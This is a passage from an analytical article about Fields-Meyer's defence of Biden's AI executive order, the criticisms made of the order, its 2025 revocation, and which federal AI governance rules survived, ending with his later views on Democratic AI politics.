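However, each agency's chief AI officer could waive some or all of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer worked for the agency that wanted to use the system, although the agency had to report waivers to OMB. The memo did not cover systems used only for research, and Biden had excluded AI in national security systems from the start, leaving it to a separate memorandum. Civil society groups objected to the exemptions. They had a point, because government surveillance and security work can seriously harm people who have little chance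 of finding out about it.

Stanford University's RegLab, by contrast, complained that the definition was too broad. OMB did tell agencies that no system was too simple to count as AI, which brought in the kind of basic statistical models that agencies had used for years. Friedler and Selbst defend including them because a simple model can have serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, uses one to score patients' health risks.

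The phrase "principal basis" narrowed the definition by leaving out systems that played only a minor part in a decision. But agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and OMB's technology office could not have supervised them all, so agencies had to judge for themselves which of their systems were covered and whether they complied. A narrower definition would have made those judgments easier to check, but it would have missed some simple systems that decide who gets help.

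## His defence of the order and his views since its repeal

Fields-Meyer made his main public defence of the order in a July 2024 article written with Nelson, six months before Trump revoked it. They argued that Congress had failed to lead on AI and that the public had lived through "two decades of disastrous self-regulation by Silicon Valley". With no federal law in place, they wrote, the order was "the nation's best hedge against the risks posed by AI". They wanted to preserve it and back it up with legislation, including California bills on people's rights and young people's privacy.

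Their point about Congress has held up. *Artificially Inevitable*, published by the New York City Public Advocate in September 2026, found that there was still no comprehensive national law on AI, so states and cities were working out their own rules.

The complaint about self-regulation is in tension with the administration's record. The safety promises that seven AI companies made in July 2023 were a form of self-regulation, and in the same summer he wrote the article, Fields-Meyer was praising Harris for securing them. The order did go further than the promises, though.

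"Best hedge" was a fair description of the order if it meant that no other federal policy covered as much. But a hedge should survive the event it guards against, and the event the authors feared most, a Trump victory, was also the one most likely to end the order. The legislation they called for would have addressed this weakness, although they did not say that the order was fragile.

They did not name the California bills. Two that fit their description were AB 2930, on discrimination by automated decision systems, which died in the legislature that August, and AB 1949, on children's data, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September. In December 2025 Trump put direct pressure on states with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state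 law, but a lawsuit can, and the threat of one may discourage legislatures from passing more. State laws were a sensible fallback, though so far a weak one. The New York City Public Advocate described the laws that states and cities had enacted as limited in number and reach.

### What the critics objected to

The 2024 Republican platform called the order "dangerous" and claimed that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI. Nelson and Fields-Meyer wrote that Trump was applying this label to support for workers and small businesses and to the protection of civil and consumer rights. That was their interpretation, because the platform did not specify which ideas it meant.

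Industry groups had made the first complaint as soon as Biden signed the order. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called it a "red tape wishlist" and predicted that it would keep new companies out of the market. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two venture capitalists who endorsed Trump in July 2024, said they were defending small technology firms and criticised Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt, doubts that this was their real grievance. He points out that much of the podcast in which they explained their endorsement was about Biden's refusal to meet them, although they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. Masnick is openly hostile to both men, however, and they may have resented the refusal and also disliked the policies.

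The burden on companies was small while the order lasted. No publicly known model had crossed the main reporting threshold when Biden signed it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule, estimating that no more than 15 companies would have to comply, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump took office. A startup building an ordinary product on someone else's model had nothing to report. The critics had a better argument about the future, since the commerce secretary could change the threshold and a reporting duty might have been a first step towards licensing, but the order's fifteen months were too short to test it.

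Others thought Biden had stretched his powers. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*, where its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, objected to his use of the Defense Production Act. The charge was also common outside Congress. Soon after the signing, the host of an AlixPartners interview told Michael Kratsios, later Trump's science adviser, that Biden was "essentially invoking broad emergency powers".

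That is accurate for one part of the order. Biden relied on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks when he told the commerce secretary to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The duty on AI developers was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department has long used the act to survey defence suppliers. Whether it also covers continuing reports on commercial software is a serious legal question that no court answered before the order was repealed.

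The complaint about political aims has some basis in the order's text. One of its eight principles was advancing equity and civil rights, and its definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A developer testing for weapons risks could reasonably think the government also cared about the social views in a model's outputs. But the order did not tell any company what its model should produce, and most of the civil rights tasks concerned laws Congress had passed decades earlier. Trump's policy is open to a similar objection. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid.

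### Whether repeal left people on their own

Nelson and Fields-Meyer summed up the Republican position as "You're on your own" and listed people they said it would abandon. As a description of the law, this was wrong for nearly everyone on the list.

They mentioned workers whose employers use automated tools to stifle a union. The National Labor Relations Act still protects those workers, and Steffens testified to the House Committee on Education and the Workforce that Americans "remain entitled to the full protections" of this and other federal labour laws. A customer cheated by a seller who uses AI can still rely on consumer protection law. A veteran whose benefits an algorithm has cut can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and then to a court. Revoking the order did not remove any of these rights, because the order had not created them.

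The teenage girl in their list, a victim of deepfake nudes, now has more protection than the order gave her. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. The act also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The slogan is more accurate as a prediction about enforcement. Few tenants or warehouse workers can afford to investigate software, so they depend on an agency to do it. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board warned employers that intrusive electronic monitoring could break labour law. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. On the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement* podcast, Fields-Meyer described a civil rights lawyer at HUD who concluded that the administration was "functionally not going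 to enforce the Fair Housing Act anymore". The lawyer took his concerns to Congress as a whistleblower and lost his job. Fields-Meyer was relaying one employee's judgement, which goes further than HUD's instruction to concentrate on intentional discrimination.

Repealing the order was only a small cause of weaker enforcement. The order never applied to the labour board, because the board is an independent regulator. HUD had already issued the guidance the order required, so a secretary who did not want to pursue disparate impact cases could have neglected them even with the order in force. Nelson and Fields-Meyer were really warning about a change of government, and the repeal pledge was a convenient symbol of it.

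### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. So the revocation stopped the tasks agencies had not finished, but the administration still had to decide what to do about the work they had completed.

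The company reports were the clearest loss, because without the order the Commerce Department had no instruction to finish its reporting rule. Biden's framework for screening synthetic DNA orders fared a little better. In May 2025 Trump told OSTP to revise or replace it rather than abandon it.

More of the rules for the government's own AI survived. In April 2025, OMB replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single "high-impact" category but kept the "principal basis" test. Agencies must still test, assess and monitor these systems, train their operators, and give people affected by a decision access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

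Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements. As before, an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

OMB dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and the duties to notify people harmed by a decision and to let them opt out where practicable. Without notice, a veteran can still ask for a person to review a cut in his benefits, but he may not know that an algorithm was involved and so may not know what to challenge. Even so, M-25-21 is much closer to its predecessor than the campaign language on either side suggested.

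The federal testing centre also outlived the order. Harris had announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, on her London trip in November 2023, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". He kept its role of testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. This was the part of its work most relevant to the looming harms in the 2024 article. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

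In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models, weeks after abandoning an earlier version. The order invites companies to let the government review the models themselves before release, whereas Biden had required companies to report their test results. A company with a worrying result can decline the review.

The government has used compulsion as well as cooperation. *Fable and Mythos are back* (Kahn, 2026) reported in July that the government had lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models but still had no transparent rules for future releases. Those controls were a far heavier intervention than anything Biden's order imposed on a developer. Masnick used the episode to mock Andreessen and Horowitz for backing Trump as AI's protector.

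In 2024 Nelson and Fields-Meyer warned that Trump's allies planned to let the industry assess the safety of its own products. That was a reasonable reading of the plans, and ending mandatory reporting was a step in that direction. But by the summer of 2026 the administration was restricting particular models through decisions that other companies could not easily predict. The industry would have found it easier to work under a published reporting rule like the one the administration had discarded.

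### What he has said since leaving the White House

In the spring of 2024, Fields-Meyer gave his first recorded talk after leaving the White House. According to a summary by its host, the Boston Global Forum, he warned that careless design could make AI systems deepen existing inequalities, and that the pursuit of profit can conflict with transparency, accountability and fairness. He also observed that privacy, surveillance and automation had become central themes in political debates around the world. The wording may be the host's rather than his. He seems to have been optimistic that society and government could still steer the technology.

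Fields-Meyer is gloomier about what government had achieved in his undated Harvard research agenda, where he writes that the United States "has never established rigorous governance of technology". In July 2024 he and Nelson had praised the Biden administration for "a serious, rigorous, comprehensive theory of AI governance". The two statements can both be true, since a government can have a rigorous theory and fail to establish it in law. The agenda does not mention the order.

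He blames the failure on large companies, which in his view use well-funded political operations to set the terms of debate. He groups the policies he wants into agency (rights and a say in decisions), economic security, and opportunity, including for small firms. He planned to look for policies that "capture the public imagination" and connect them to issues people already organise around, such as healthcare and workers' rights. Much of this resembles the aims he had attributed to the order, but the emphasis on winning public attention is new.

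He explained why in an essay for The Contrarian, a political news site, published between August and November 2026. The essay contains his most direct comment on the administration's work. He describes his own part modestly, saying he "worked with colleagues" to develop the order. Even before the 2024 election, he writes, he felt that "something was missing from our approach". He and his colleagues were pursuing a policy project but had failed to unite around a political one. Most Americans did not yet know enough about AI or how it affected them, so officials were acting "without a real mandate from the public".

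Fields-Meyer admits that the administration did too little politics, which is almost the reverse of Adam Thierer's complaint that the order had politicised AI. Both could be right, because an order that the public barely noticed could still become a partisan target in Washington.

The admission is also limited, because he does not criticise any clause of the order or discuss its reliance on guidance, the waivers available to agencies or how easily a successor could revoke it. He writes that the second Trump administration "mooted" the work and dismantled AI governance in favour of "mutual enrichment with Silicon Valley". "Mooted" is too strong, at least for the part of the programme that governs federal agencies, because the minimum practices survive in M-25-21.

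His view of public opinion has shifted too. In 2024 he and Nelson cited "survey after survey" as evidence that Americans were worried about AI and wanted the government to lead, but he now says there was no mandate. The most likely way to reconcile these claims is that people told pollsters they were worried but did not vote on the issue, which is a good reason to be careful with those surveys.

He believes the mandate has now arrived. He cites graduates booing mentions of AI at recent ceremonies and residents organising against data centres in Michigan, Georgia and other states. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) was more cautious in August. It judged that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the effect of data centres on electricity costs, but agreed with him that the Democratic Party had no clear vision for the technology. Local anger about power bills may not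 turn into support for rules on hiring software, and he offers little evidence that it will.

Fields-Meyer sees a risk that Democrats will address only data centres. He approves of proposals such as Representative Ro Khanna's "Data Center Bill of Rights", which would let communities reject new centres and would set federal limits on electricity prices. But he also wants the party to take on workplace surveillance, algorithmic pricing of rent and groceries, and the sale of young people's data. He compares the present to the financial crisis, when in his view Democrats gave families relief but did not turn public anger into a wider challenge to Wall Street's power.

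The essay is mostly about how to present such an agenda. He refers readers to research and advocacy groups, including the Roosevelt Institute and the AI Now Institute, for its substance. He wants ideas that a president could announce in a State of the Union address, and lists several familiar proposals that he considers too "wonky" to compete for attention. One of them is "fight algorithmic discrimination", a central phrase of the Blueprint he helped to write and of the order's civil rights clauses. He does not point out the connection, but this is probably the closest he has come to criticising the language of his own work.

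He suggests cancelling student debt, banning non-compete agreements and universal healthcare as models of clear and ambitious policy. He chose them for their effect on public debate, and on that point he has a case. But the Supreme Court struck down Biden's main student debt plan in 2023, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the Federal Trade Commission's ban on non-compete agreements in 2024, before it took effect. In both cases officials had tried to make a large change using existing authority, as Biden did with AI. Universal healthcare would need an act of Congress, as would most of what Fields-Meyer now wants on AI, but he writes much more in his essay about winning voters than about getting a bill through the Senate.
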